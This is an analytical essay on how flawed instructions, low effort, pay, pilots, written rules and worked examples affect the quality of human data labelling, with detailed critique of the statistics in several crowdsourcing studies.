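Estimates of how often instructions are flawed vary widely, mainly because researchers counted different things as flaws. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) found faulty instructions in 27% of the Mechanical Turk tasks it examined. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) found at least one defect in 77% of researchers' published guidelines for judging computer-written text.

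| Study | What they examined | Who judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadiraju and colleagues | 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks, 2013–14 | Five crowd workers per task | Average clarity 3.77 out of 5 |
| Nouri and colleagues | 1,332 distinct descriptions from the same data | At least three crowd workers per description | 34% at least partly unclear |
| Wu and Quinn | 135 Mechanical Turk tasks, each from a different requester | Three crowd workers per task | Average 4.10 out of 5 for wording, order and what to submit |
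| Huynh and colleagues | 56 language and speech tasks, August 2021 | One researcher | 27% with faulty instructions |
| Ruan and colleagues | 227 published guidelines, 2020–22 | Two students per guideline, and a third if they disagreed | 77% with at least one defect |

The first three results are less alarming than the other two. An average of 3.77 means crowd workers found the typical task moderately clear. That average also counts some tasks many times, because only 2,663 of the 7,007 descriptions remained after Nouri and colleagues removed near-copies. Their figure of 34% includes descriptions with a middle score, for which workers partly agreed and partly disagreed that the description was unclear. Without those, it falls to 25%. Leaving out the middle scores also lowers the share of descriptions that lacked clear acceptance criteria (the standard the requester uses to decide whether to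 pay) from 52% to 25%. Since the descriptions averaged just over 20 words, some requesters may have given the details elsewhere.

Wu and Quinn expected to find that unclear tasks were widespread, but workers gave 125 of the 135 tasks an average of at least 3 for wording, order and what to submit. An expert who checked the same tasks against the guides found that up to 81% explained what each answer meant, but 77% of requesters didn't explain their acceptance criteria. Wu and Quinn suggest survivorship bias as one reason for the good scores, since requesters who write bad tasks get bad data and may leave the site. They also left out tasks that were blank or hid their instructions until a worker accepted the job.

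The workers in these three studies rated the clarity of tasks they had read but not done. Ratings of this kind probably miss many edge cases. For example, a definition of hate speech may seem clear until the labeller reaches a sarcastic post.

One of the researchers on the 2021 audit got closer to the real experience by signing up as a new Mechanical Turk worker and checking the site every day for a week. Of the 56 tasks, seven wouldn't open and 15 had faulty instructions, which is about 31% of the tasks whose instructions were visible. Twelve of the 15 defined or gave examples for only some of the answer options, two had instructions that seemed sensible until the researcher tried the task, and one was vague. None was completely incomprehensible. The 31% figure rests on one person's judgement and leaves out 46 other tasks that were closed to new workers. The requesters of those tasks tended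 to choose their labellers more carefully and may have written better instructions too.

Ruan and colleagues used the strictest standard. They looked for seven kinds of defect, plus a category for anything else, and a guideline failed if it had even one:

- ignoring ethical issues such as privacy
- wording that favours one result
- an ambiguous task definition
- unclear rating criteria
- no rule for edge cases
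- assuming knowledge that labellers may not have
- needlessly rigid or complicated steps

Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common flaws. In an example written to illustrate the list, the requester asks labellers to rank one human-written summary and three computer-written ones without saying whether to judge them against the original film reviews or the human summary, so even an expert would have to guess. But the same example also fails for not saying what to do with ties, which could affect a few labels, and for not mentioning whether the reviewers consented to the use of their reviews, which probably wouldn't affect any.

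Whether an instruction is defective can also depend on the purpose of the labelling. Ruan and colleagues marked one real guideline in their data as ambiguous. It told labellers to choose the image caption that was more "descriptive and/or figurative" and said that the choice was subjective. Marking it as ambiguous is fair for prescriptive labelling, but descriptive labelling is supposed to leave the choice open.

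Only 202 of the 677 papers surveyed on human evaluation had published any guidelines, and the unpublished guidelines could be better or worse. Together, I think these studies are good evidence that serious gaps are common, perhaps in a quarter to a third of small online tasks, but weak evidence for anything more precise. None of the five surveys measured how many wrong labels the gaps caused.

### Effort, screening, pay and time

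Some labellers don't try, even some with excellent records. Nouri and colleagues, who had tightened their requirements after a pilot, hired people with an approval rate above 95% and Mechanical Turk's "master" status, which the site awards for good performance. Even so, three of the 33 participants each judged over 150 descriptions and, for more than 95% of them, answered "strongly disagree" to every statement about a flaw. The researchers discarded all the answers from these three people.

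Discarding people who saw no flaws was probably the right decision, but the labels alone can't prove it. Someone who has done thousands of these tasks might honestly find nearly all of them clear. Discarding these people also raises the share of descriptions that count as flawed, so the 34% figure depends partly on that decision.

*DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual defences against careless work and presents a toolkit for requesters that includes most of them. A requester can give labellers a qualification test before they start, and mix in items that have gold labels or that the same person has already answered. The toolkit also flags anyone whose working time is more than two standard deviations from the average, or who gives the same answer to every question. These checks are good at catching bots and random guessing. A wrong answer on a gold-label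 item is weaker evidence of carelessness when the instructions are ambiguous, because a careful labeller who reads the instructions differently from the requester will also get it wrong.

A labeller's approval rate can also fall because of a requester's bad instructions. According to Huynh and colleagues' 2021 audit, some requesters post a badly made task, see poor results, reject all of the work and post a corrected version. Good labellers then lose their pay and their approval rate drops, so later requesters who screen by approval rate may turn them away.

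The evidence on pay is mixed. *DialCrowd* cites one study in which higher pay improved quality, another in which quality rose and then fell as pay increased, and several in which quality stayed the same. Low pay could still lower quality by discouraging people from reading the instructions. In the 2021 audit, 24 of the 54 tasks with recorded pay paid less than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Huynh and colleagues suggest that people who have to accept such work to pay the rent may rush through the instructions to earn more per hour.

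Labellers employed by contractors also report being rushed. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the US and 15 interviews. Among respondents who were given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The union has an interest in publicising bad conditions. The survey also didn't compare labels made with more and less time, so it can't show how many errors time pressure causes.

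If the workers are right, though, much of what looks like low effort results from how companies organise the work. A labeller with four minutes for an item that needs ten has to skip something, and long instructions are easy to skip. This supports the view that requesters share the blame, but it doesn't show that rewriting the instructions would solve the problem.

### Labellers who use AI

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) gives the clearest case of labellers breaking a rule they understood. OpenAI's contractors read and rate ChatGPT's responses, and some projects have more than 10,000 contractors. The companies that employ them forbid them to use AI for the work. Cox spoke to three contractors, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for doing it anyway. One said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that would get someone removed quickly,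 and that many people in a group of thousands had been caught.

Another contractor, who had needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work, admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter. A fourth, who had worked for various AI companies, chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also giving ratings.

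These anonymous accounts from a handful of people show that the problem exists but not how large it is. The employers may not know either. An internal document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detection software, because it's unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. Reviewers who rely on these signs could miss careful use of AI and wrongly suspect an honest labeller who works fast and uses a lot of dashes.

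A chatbot may well answer factual questions correctly more often than the labeller who consults it, but its judgement of a response doesn't tell the requester what people think of that response. If five labellers ask the same chatbot, the requester pays for five opinions but gets only one, and majority voting may not catch the chatbot's mistakes because all five labellers can submit the same wrong answer. Their labels would also look unusually reliable, because the labellers would agree with each other and answer repeated items consistently.

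Reviewers also don't tell labellers why they suspect AI use, so that labellers can't learn to hide it. That makes sense for catching cheats, but if labellers weren't told what makes a good label either, honest ones would have to guess. A requester can explain the labelling standard in full without revealing how reviewers detect AI use.

### Which errors better instructions could fix

Better instructions directly reduce ambiguity. They can also help with some difficult items, for example by explaining a technical term or telling labellers where to look up a dose, but they can't give a layperson a pharmacist's knowledge. They do little to prevent slips, and they won't stop labellers from choosing at random or pasting the task into a chatbot, since the OpenAI contractors already had a clear rule against using AI.

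Long instructions may reduce effort. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, the version that explained the acceptance criteria had 199 words, against an average of about 91 for the others. The share of people who accepted the task after seeing it was 45 percentage points lower than for the version that broke every rule. Wu and Quinn suspect that the length put people off, although a detailed list of reasons for rejection might put them off even if it were short. Labellers at a contractor usually can't turn a task down so easily and might skim the instructions instead. The result matters because acceptance criteria were what instructions most often lacked in both Wu and Quinn's survey and Nouri and colleagues'.

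No one has measured how many of the errors in a large preference dataset come from each of the four sources, so the share that better instructions could remove is unknown. The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues gives one indication, because raw agreement was about 73% with the short definition and 94% with the full guidelines. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, since random assignment should have given each group a similar number of careless workers.

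Suppose that, of the 20 people given the full guidelines, those who read them carefully all gave identical answers and the rest flipped a coin. Two coin-flippers would have lowered agreement to about 90%, so there could have been at most one. A similar number of coin-flippers in the other group would explain only a small part of its disagreement. Some careless workers might have escaped notice by always choosing the more common answer. But for borderline posts like these, most of the disagreement seems to have come from the lack of a detailed shared standard.

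A requester can use gold items to roughly tell these causes apart. If one labeller misses many different items, including easy ones, the labeller is the likely problem. If many labellers give the same wrong answer to the same item, the requester should show the item and the instructions to a few experts without discussing it with them first. If the experts agree with the gold label, the item is probably just difficult. If they split, or agree on a different answer, the requester should suspect the instructions or the gold label before blaming the labellers.

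## Pilot rounds with a few labellers

In a pilot round, the requester gives a small sample of items to a few labellers, looks at their answers and at what confused them, and revises the task before the main collection starts. A pilot can expose an unclear instruction earlier than gold items, which can do so only after the requester has paid for some of the labels.

A pilot tests the task, while a screening test (often called a qualification test) tests the labellers. Checks during collection, such as hidden gold items, test whether the work is still good enough. A requester could use the same ten items for all three purposes but should react differently to a wrong answer. In a screening test, the requester may turn the labeller away, but in a pilot, they should first ask whether the instructions caused the mistake. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored the same ten chatbot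 responses from 0 to 3 before the main work and discussed any scores that were at least two points apart. Their instructions made clear that nobody would grade this round, which matters because labellers who think they are taking a test have a reason to hide their doubts.

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) describes a three-step process for having crowd workers label research abstracts. The researchers first ran small pilots to check a new labelling interface. They then posted a $1 screening task, in which workers watched a tutorial, read the instructions and labelled one abstract. Finally, they released the work in batches, checked the labels after each batch, and barred workers who did badly.

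Few researchers mention pilots, screening tests or gold items. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined papers that introduced text datasets. Of the roughly 300 that used human labellers, 22% mentioned a pilot, 18% a screening test and 9% gold items. Others may have taken these steps without reporting them.

*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, advises against expecting usable data from a pilot. If the requester changes a rule after the pilot, the labels they have already paid for still follow the old one, and adding them to the dataset would mix two standards.

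### Prototype tasks

Gaikwad and colleagues turned the pilot into a fixed procedure, which they call a prototype task. They built it into Daemo, an online marketplace for crowd work, where every new task had to go through it:

1. The requester picks a few inputs, such as a handful of restaurants to label.
2. The requester adds a feedback form to the bottom of the task. It can be a single text box, or three boxes that start "I like...", "I wish..." and "What if...".
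3. Between three and seven workers do the task and comment on it.
4. The requester reads the comments and the answers, and revises the task.
5. The requester launches the revised task.

To test the procedure, they recruited seven experienced requesters and asked each to design three tasks:

- **Sorting.** Workers decided whether each of ten websites was for or against legalising marijuana, or neither. One difficulty was how to classify a newspaper that neutrally reported a court decision in favour of legalisation.
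- **Search.** Workers copied text from eight web pages to answer search queries such as "dog body temperature". Without careful instructions, people tend to copy a whole block of text instead of just the answer.
- **Description.** Workers summarised a YouTube video, so the requester had to specify a length and style.

The requesters received a short description of each task and the correct results, which the workers did not see. A few workers on Mechanical Turk tried each task and commented on it, and the requesters then revised their designs. The researchers ran the original and revised versions at the same time, assigning workers to them at random. The requesters chose the better set from each pair of results without knowing which version had produced it.

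They chose the results of the revised task 51 times and those of the original 31 times, so the revised version won 62% of the comparisons. With no real difference, each version should win about 41 times. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the distance from that expectation, is

(51 − 41)² / 41 + (31 − 41)² / 41 = 4.878.

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Workers complained most about the interface and accessibility, which made up 49% of the feedback. They also pointed out vague instructions, missing examples and bad grammar. One said the summary task didn't specify a format or length. Another had skipped a page that didn't answer a question about nutrition, and wanted the instructions to cover such pages as well as broken links. A third asked about the pay: "40min for 0.03$?" Because so much of the feedback concerned the interface, some of the improvement may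 have come from changes such as clickable links rather than from clearer rules, and the overall result doesn't separate the two.

### How strong the evidence is

The chi-squared test assumes the 82 judgements are independent, but they came from seven people, or about 12 each. One requester who revised especially well, or who liked longer answers, could have affected a dozen judgements. A common correction divides chi-squared by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With this correction, the result is no longer significant if ρ exceeds about 0.025, a very weak correlation.

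A stricter test would count each requester once. Seven coin flips all come up the same 1.6% of the time, and at least six of the seven match 12.5% of the time. The result would be significant only if all seven requesters had mostly preferred the revised version, and we can't tell from the total of 51 to 31 whether they did. Gaikwad and colleagues argue that a significant result with only seven participants implies a large effect. But they tested 82 judgements, and 62% is a fairly modest majority.

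The people who designed the tasks also judged the results. They didn't know which version of a task each result came from, but they could sometimes have guessed. For example, a requester who had added a 50-word limit to the summary task would probably recognise the summaries that followed it. Asking requesters makes sense because they decide what counts as a good result, but the researchers already had correct answers for the sorting and search tasks, and a count of correct answers would have been harder to influence.

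The experiment also had no group of requesters who revised their tasks without feedback, so it compares first drafts with second drafts and can't show how much the workers' comments added. People often improve a draft just by returning to it, and these requesters had seen some sample answers too. The researchers had chosen tasks that people were likely to misread, which left more room for improvement than many tasks would.

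Even so, random assignment gave the two versions similar groups of workers. If the difference is real, it came from the task design, which supports the view that requesters are partly responsible for poor labels. A requester deciding whether to run a pilot may not need to know which part helps, because a pilot provides comments, sample answers and a reason to write a second draft.

### What a few labellers can find

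Suppose each labeller notices a particular flaw with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n labellers notices it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each labeller independently has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that three labellers all miss it is 0.7³, or 34%, so at least one of them finds it 66% of the time.

| Chance that one labeller notices the flaw | 3 labellers | 5 labellers | 7 labellers | Labellers needed for a 95% chance |
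|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 92% | 9 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 52% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 30% | 59 |

Pilots of three to seven people work well for finding obvious flaws but miss most of the subtle ones. Some researchers therefore calculate how many people they need to find the subtle flaws too. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey in Palestine, used this calculation to set its pilot size at 59 people.

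The case for small pilots comes from software and website testing. In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, Nielsen (2000) reported that a single user finds 31% of a design's problems on average, so five users find about 85%. With a budget for 15 users, Nielsen recommended three rounds of five, so that the designer can fix problems after each round and check the fixes in the next. These checks matter because a fix can fail or create a new problem. Changes to labelling instructions carry the same risk, since a new rule for one kind of item may contradict an old rule for another.

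The 31% figure is an average, and the chance of finding a flaw varies a lot. Suppose each labeller has a 55% chance of spotting each of the easy flaws, which make up half the total, and a 5% chance of spotting each of the hard ones. The average chance is 30%. Five labellers would find about 98% of the easy flaws and 23% of the hard ones, or 60% overall, compared with 83% if every flaw had a 30% chance of being spotted. Results also depend on who takes part. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003) tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five had found 99% of the problems, and others only 55%. With ten users, the worst group had found 80%.

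Labellers may be less likely to report flaws than the users in these tests, because they can misread an instruction without realising it, whereas a user who can't find a button knows that something is wrong. A labeller who is sure that the "better" reply means the friendlier one, for example, has no problem to report. To catch such misreadings, the requester has to label the pilot items too and look for differences, or ask labellers to explain some of their answers.

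#### The choice of pilot items

Labellers in a pilot can only notice problems with the items they see. If a kind of item makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of ten has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of including at least one. Having more labellers work on the same ten items doesn't raise that chance. In a dataset of 40,000 items, the requester could easily launch the full task without a rule for the 400 items of that kind.

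| Share of the data | Chance of appearing among 10 items | Chance of appearing among 50 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot of about 50 items, after which the researchers revised the guidelines. Five people then labelled each item in the main collection. The researchers argue that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements, because all five labellers gave different answers on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because an unclear rule usually splits people between two readings, not five. Even five labellers choosing at random among five options would all differ only about 4% of the time.

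A requester is more likely to find problems with the instructions by piloting them on difficult items than on random ones. Klie and colleagues recommend including as many difficult items and corner cases as possible, and Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, asked crowd workers to find them, a method covered in a later section. However, Klie and colleagues also suggest using the pilot to estimate how long each item takes and what the project will cost. A sample full of difficult items will probably make both estimates too high, and it will make agreement look worse than on ordinary items. A requester who needs a budget as well as better instructions should include some randomly chosen items and analyse them separately.

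### How researchers report their pilots

Published pilots could show how much these rounds improve labels, but most papers give too little detail about them. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 171 articles from 2012 to 2021 on work that included a pilot with crowd workers. Three-quarters of the articles covered the pilot in only a few sentences or a footnote. About 60% did not report how many workers took part, how many tasks they did or what they earned, while 14% reported all three.

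In the 50 articles that allowed an exact count, the average pilot had 112 workers, far more than a prototype task has. A few large pilots raise this average, and some pilots had only three workers. Researchers may also be more likely to report the number when it is large.

Many of the pilots also had little to do with instructions. About 21% of the articles reported using a pilot to set the pay, 8% to improve the instructions and 6% to collect open-ended feedback from workers. These are minimum figures, since many descriptions were vague. For example, one article mentions having "iterated extensively in pilot studies with crowd workers", which doesn't help another requester decide what to change.

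Oppenlaender and colleagues suspect that pilots often underpay people. Requesters run pilots to find out how long a task takes, so they have to guess how much to pay, and very few articles mentioned bonuses to make up for a low guess. Oppenlaender and colleagues want authors to report at least the platform, the number of workers, the number of tasks and the pay per task, which fits in one pair of brackets. This would make it easier to judge the size and fairness of a pilot. A requester who wants to learn how to write better instructions would also need the wording before and after each change, and the problem that led to it.

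The review covers only research articles that mention a pilot, so it can't show how many projects skip one or what AI companies do. Klie and colleagues found that few researchers had measured how much the standard quality methods improve the data. The prototype-task experiment is therefore unusual, despite its weaknesses, because it tried to measure this for pilots with crowd workers.

### Pilots with experts

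Expert labellers cost more and are harder to find, but a requester can bring a few of them together to discuss their disagreements. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on language models developed at Thomson Reuters for legal and other professional work, recommend a procedure for this:

1. Choose experts in the right speciality. A cardiologist can't stand in for a radiologist.
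2. Check the draft guidelines for common defects, using the list from Ruan and colleagues. A language model can write the draft and look for remaining defects, with a person revising it in between.
3. Pick a varied calibration batch that contains many edge cases.
4. Have the experts label the batch independently.
5. Discuss the disagreements and update the guidelines.
6. Have the experts label the full set, again independently.
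7. Measure agreement, then return only the disputed items for discussion.

If two experts can't agree in either discussion, a neutral expert whom the requester chose in advance decides.

The experts label independently first because discussion can hide disagreement. If a senior lawyer speaks first and the others follow, the requester won't learn that they read the rule differently. Returning only the disputed items saves expensive time but leaves shared mistakes in place. Suppose two experts answer 100 yes-or-no items, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, they will both be right on 64 items, disagree on 32 and both be wrong on 4. Nobody will look at those 4 items again, and shared mistakes will be more common if an unclear rule misleads both experts in the same way. Checking a random sample of the agreed items would help the requester estimate how many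 are wrong.

Chen, Parker and colleagues say that skipping the calibration round is the most common cause of low agreement between labellers. They give no agreement figures from before and after such a round, so the claim rests on their experience.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports how agreement changed after labellers held a discussion, although this followed a full round of labelling instead of a pilot. Two people judged 120 recorded runs of AI agents on three questions. On one question they agreed on only 65.0% of runs, so they met and revised the guidelines. In the second round they agreed on 74.2%, or 11 more runs. Kappa was still only 0.306, partly because both labellers answered "yes" for most runs. The researchers had decided in advance to hold one meeting and did not repeat the process to reach a target. Since the labellers had already judged the runs once,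 some of the gain may have come from familiarity with them rather than the new wording.

Another risk of repeating a pilot until agreement is high enough is that labellers who keep discussing items together can develop shared habits that never get into the guidelines. Experts who write a task and then pilot it themselves can likewise fill gaps in the guidelines with knowledge that other labellers lack. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend that experts or project managers do the first rounds and that the intended labellers then test the task.

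*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, repeated its pilot until agreement was stable and then checked the guidelines on newcomers. Two people who had not helped to develop the guidelines used them to label 30 randomly chosen conversations. Their agreement was 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair. Thirty conversations are too few to show that the newcomers did better, and the paper doesn't say whether it used the same agreement measure for both pairs. But the guidelines seem to have worked for people who had missed the discussions. This matters even more for a project with thousands of labellers, because most of them will have only the written instructions.

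## Written rules and worked examples

After a pilot, a requester usually has a list of things to add to the instructions, each as a rule, a worked example or both. These additions make the instructions longer, but labellers tend to want the extra detail. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) surveyed 298 professional labellers at five companies. The labellers named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating and poor input data, and they expected both fuller text and pictures to help. An experiment by the same researchers suggests that pictures do help but that fuller text, for that task at least, does not.

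### Longer text and pictures

The labellers in the experiment had to outline every surgical instrument in frames from videos of keyhole bowel surgery. Four annotation companies supplied 156 of the labellers, and the other 708 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read one of three versions of the instructions.

| Version | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 168 words on 7 slides | Short definitions and the most common cases |
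| Extended text | 446 words on 10 slides | Fuller definitions, counterexamples in words, and some uncommon cases, such as writing that covers part of the image |
| Extended text with pictures | 961 words on 16 slides | All of this, plus marked-up pictures and rare cases |

The four companies and Mechanical Turk each labelled the same 234 frames four times under every version, producing 14,040 labelled images. The researchers had picked about half of the frames by hand, mostly because something such as blur or overlapping instruments made them difficult.

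They compared each outline with a reference outline using the Dice coefficient:

2 × overlap / (labeller's area + correct area).

A perfect match scores 1. If the labeller marks 100 pixels, the instrument covers 120, and 90 pixels are in both, the score is (2 × 90)/(100 + 120), or 0.82. A severe error meant a score of 0 for at least one instrument, for example because the labeller missed it completely.

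The extended text made no significant difference to the number of severe errors, which changed by between −32% and +15% depending on the provider, with a median of almost zero. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by a median of 34% compared with the extended text. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between images and between labellers, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times those with minimal text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an image with a 50% chance of a severe error under minimal text would have a 27% chance with pictures, and a 20% chance would fall to about 8%.

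The pictures mainly helped labellers find the instruments, especially in difficult images. Once labellers had found an instrument, the pictures made no significant difference to how well they outlined it.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of pictures. The version with pictures also contained all of the extended text, had more than twice as many words as that text, and covered rare cases that the other versions left out. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a version with 168 words and pictures.

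They also tested the versions in a fixed order, with the shortest first and at least ten days between rounds, so that nobody could pass on details from a fuller version. Each round used new labellers, but those in later rounds could have heard about the frames from colleagues. That probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because the second group could have heard about them too and did no better than the first.

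### When more text helps

More text clearly helped in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where labellers agreed with each other far more when given the full guidelines than when given a short definition. The results may differ from those of Rädsch and colleagues because the two sets of labellers needed different help. People already have opinions about which posts are hateful, so they need to know whose standard to apply, which a written rule can specify. Labellers of surgical images know that forceps are an instrument but have trouble recognising them in a dark, blurred image, and a written description may not help much with that. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it. The experiments also differed in what they measured, which was agreement for Röttger and colleagues and accuracy for Rädsch and colleagues.

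A short rule can also be enough if it settles the right question. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle both images and text, experts earned $250 an hour comparing pairs of responses, and it was still hard to get them to agree. A key improvement came from asking them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, but the paper doesn't report agreement before and after the change, so its effect could be large or small. The rule also leaves the experts to decide what counts as major. In the earlier painkiller example, two careful people could still disagree about whether a slightly wrong dose is a major error.

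Labellers can also miss or misread an existing rule. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), students marked which aspects of something a text praised or criticised. Agreement varied unusually widely between batches. The researchers attributed this to students misreading the guidelines, and added a warning to the screen that crowd workers later used for the same task. Based on two experiments, *Enhancing Big Data in the Social Sciences with Crowdsourcing* (2016) recommends giving workers full instructions and examples, but using size, colour and position to make the most important points stand out. Rare cases can then stay in the document without every worker being expected to remember them.

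### Professional and crowd labellers

In the surgical-image experiment, who labelled the images mattered more than which instructions they were given. With the same instructions and kind of image, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker (credible interval 0.06 to 0.12).

With minimal text, the median company made 307 severe errors and the Mechanical Turk workers made 549, over 936 labelled images each, so professionals made well over 9% as many errors. If each image counts as at most one error, the odds ratio is about 0.34. The model's figure of 0.09 is lower partly because it compares individual labellers on the same image, and such ratios are usually further from 1 than ratios of overall totals.

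There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- **Practice.** Each professional labelled 72 images, while each crowd worker labelled four.
- **Reading time.** The longest instructions came to about 13 words per image for a professional and 240 for a crowd worker, who had much less reason to read them. Adding pictures reduced severe errors by 34% at the median company but by only 14% on Mechanical Turk.
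- **Software.** The companies and Mechanical Turk used different labelling tools.
- **Deliberately careless work.** In a 2024 follow-up, the researchers classified about 20% of the Mechanical Turk images as spam, meaning that someone had submitted poor work on purpose to get paid. They found none from the companies. This was despite accepting only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate.

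Even with spam excluded, every company's share of images without severe errors was more than twice Mechanical Turk's. The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same work cost on Mechanical Turk.

The annotation company understand.ai sponsored the labels for the first study and had employed the study's lead author. The four companies are anonymous. The researchers chose them for their track records, so another company might do worse.

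Crowd workers can do much better on other tasks. In *Why They Link* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers sorted social media posts by the author's reason for including a link, and their labels matched those of experts with a kappa of 0.79. The workers agreed with one another far less (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22), so the match with experts probably reflects the workers' combined answers. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, crowd workers agreed with one another about as much as students did. Both tasks involved choosing from a fixed list of categories, which probably takes less practice than drawing outlines.

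### Better instructions or more checking

Annotation companies often have an experienced reviewer check every label, and correct it if necessary, before the requester receives it. The follow-up, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), compared labels from the four companies before and after review. The full dataset contained 57,648 outlines by 924 labellers, and 34 reviewers did the checking.

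Having a reviewer check the labels made little difference. Review did not substantially improve labels made with the minimal text instructions. With either of the longer versions, it left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Reviewers fixed at most a small proportion of the severe errors. Labellers whose instructions included pictures did far better without a reviewer than labellers with poorer instructions did with one.

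Review may have done little partly because reviewers used the same instructions as the labellers. If the instructions don't cover writing on top of the image, a reviewer has to guess how to handle it, just as a labeller does. However, review also did little when everyone had the fullest version of the instructions, so gaps in them can't be the whole explanation.

The follow-up has the same three versions and the same number of Mechanical Turk workers as the first experiment, so it appears to reuse that experiment's labels, with an extra round from the companies. It therefore adds evidence about review but does not independently test the instructions.

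Rädsch and colleagues recommend improving the instructions first and paying for review second. They say better instructions take relatively few resources, though they give no figures for the cost of writing them. The advice makes most sense for large projects, because the requester pays to write the instructions once but pays for review on every image. Some review may still be worth the money for images with dark, overlapping or partly hidden instruments, where it was more likely to improve the labels. A requester could send only those images to a reviewer.

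### Examples for a hard-to-define category

Worked examples had less effect in a randomised experiment on matching news headlines to fact-checks, *Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching* (2020). All 204 participants read the same basic instructions and passed a comprehension check, then judged whether the headline and fact-check in each of eight pairs were relevant to each other. One group saw no examples, another saw written examples, and a third also saw an infographic with an example.

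| Group | People | Average correct out of 8 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 69 | 4.72 | 0.23 |
| Written examples | 70 | 5.06 | 0.15 |
| Written examples and infographic | 65 | 5.14 | 0.16 |

The researchers concluded that examples did not improve accuracy or agreement, but that conclusion is too firm for accuracy. Neither group with examples did significantly better at the usual 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval for written examples runs from a loss of about 0.1 questions to a gain of about 0.8. Combining the two groups gives a gain of 0.37 questions, which is borderline significant. The comprehension check also removed 56 people, who may have had the most to gain from an example.

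The category was hard to define. Three of the researchers discussed the correct answers at length and took a majority vote when they disagreed. They decided that a headline about a surge in hepatitis A at the border was relevant to a claim blaming immigrants for an outbreak in San Diego, but that a headline about Texas cities at risk of measles was not relevant to a claim blaming immigrants for measles. A labeller could easily learn from a few examples and still get one of these wrong. Written examples raised accuracy on one pair from 37% to 66% but lowered it on another from 91% to 84%, so they may have changed which headlines people counted as relevant without making the category much clearer.

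The clearest result was that the groups with examples scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a five-point confidence scale. The researchers interpreted this as greater confidence without greater accuracy, but the scale may have run the other way. The paper lists the options from "extremely confident" to "not confident at all", and if 1 meant "extremely confident", the examples made people less confident. People without examples averaged 1.4, which under the researchers' interpretation means they had almost no confidence in their answers. That seems unlikely for a task like this.

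Other experiments have found larger benefits. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, labellers who saw examples were almost always more accurate than those who saw none, and ambiguous examples worked better than random ones.

### Training by worked example

An example can also show how to do a task. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied questions that take several web searches to answer. Workers had to write down each step as well as the answer. The researchers assigned about 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers to one of five groups. Four groups did two training tasks, and then everyone got the same five test questions.

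| Training | Correct answers | Workers who finished everything | Average pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0 |
| Solve two extra questions | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Solve two questions, seeing an expert's solution after each | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions was the most effective kind of training and cost the least. Uneven dropout makes some of these comparisons unreliable, because the people who stay for an hour of difficult searches may be better at them. But about as many people finished in the group that read solutions as in the group with no training, so dropout probably doesn't explain the 13-point difference between them. If weaker workers were more likely to leave, dropout would have raised the results of the groups that solved extra questions,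 yet those groups still did worse than the group that read solutions.

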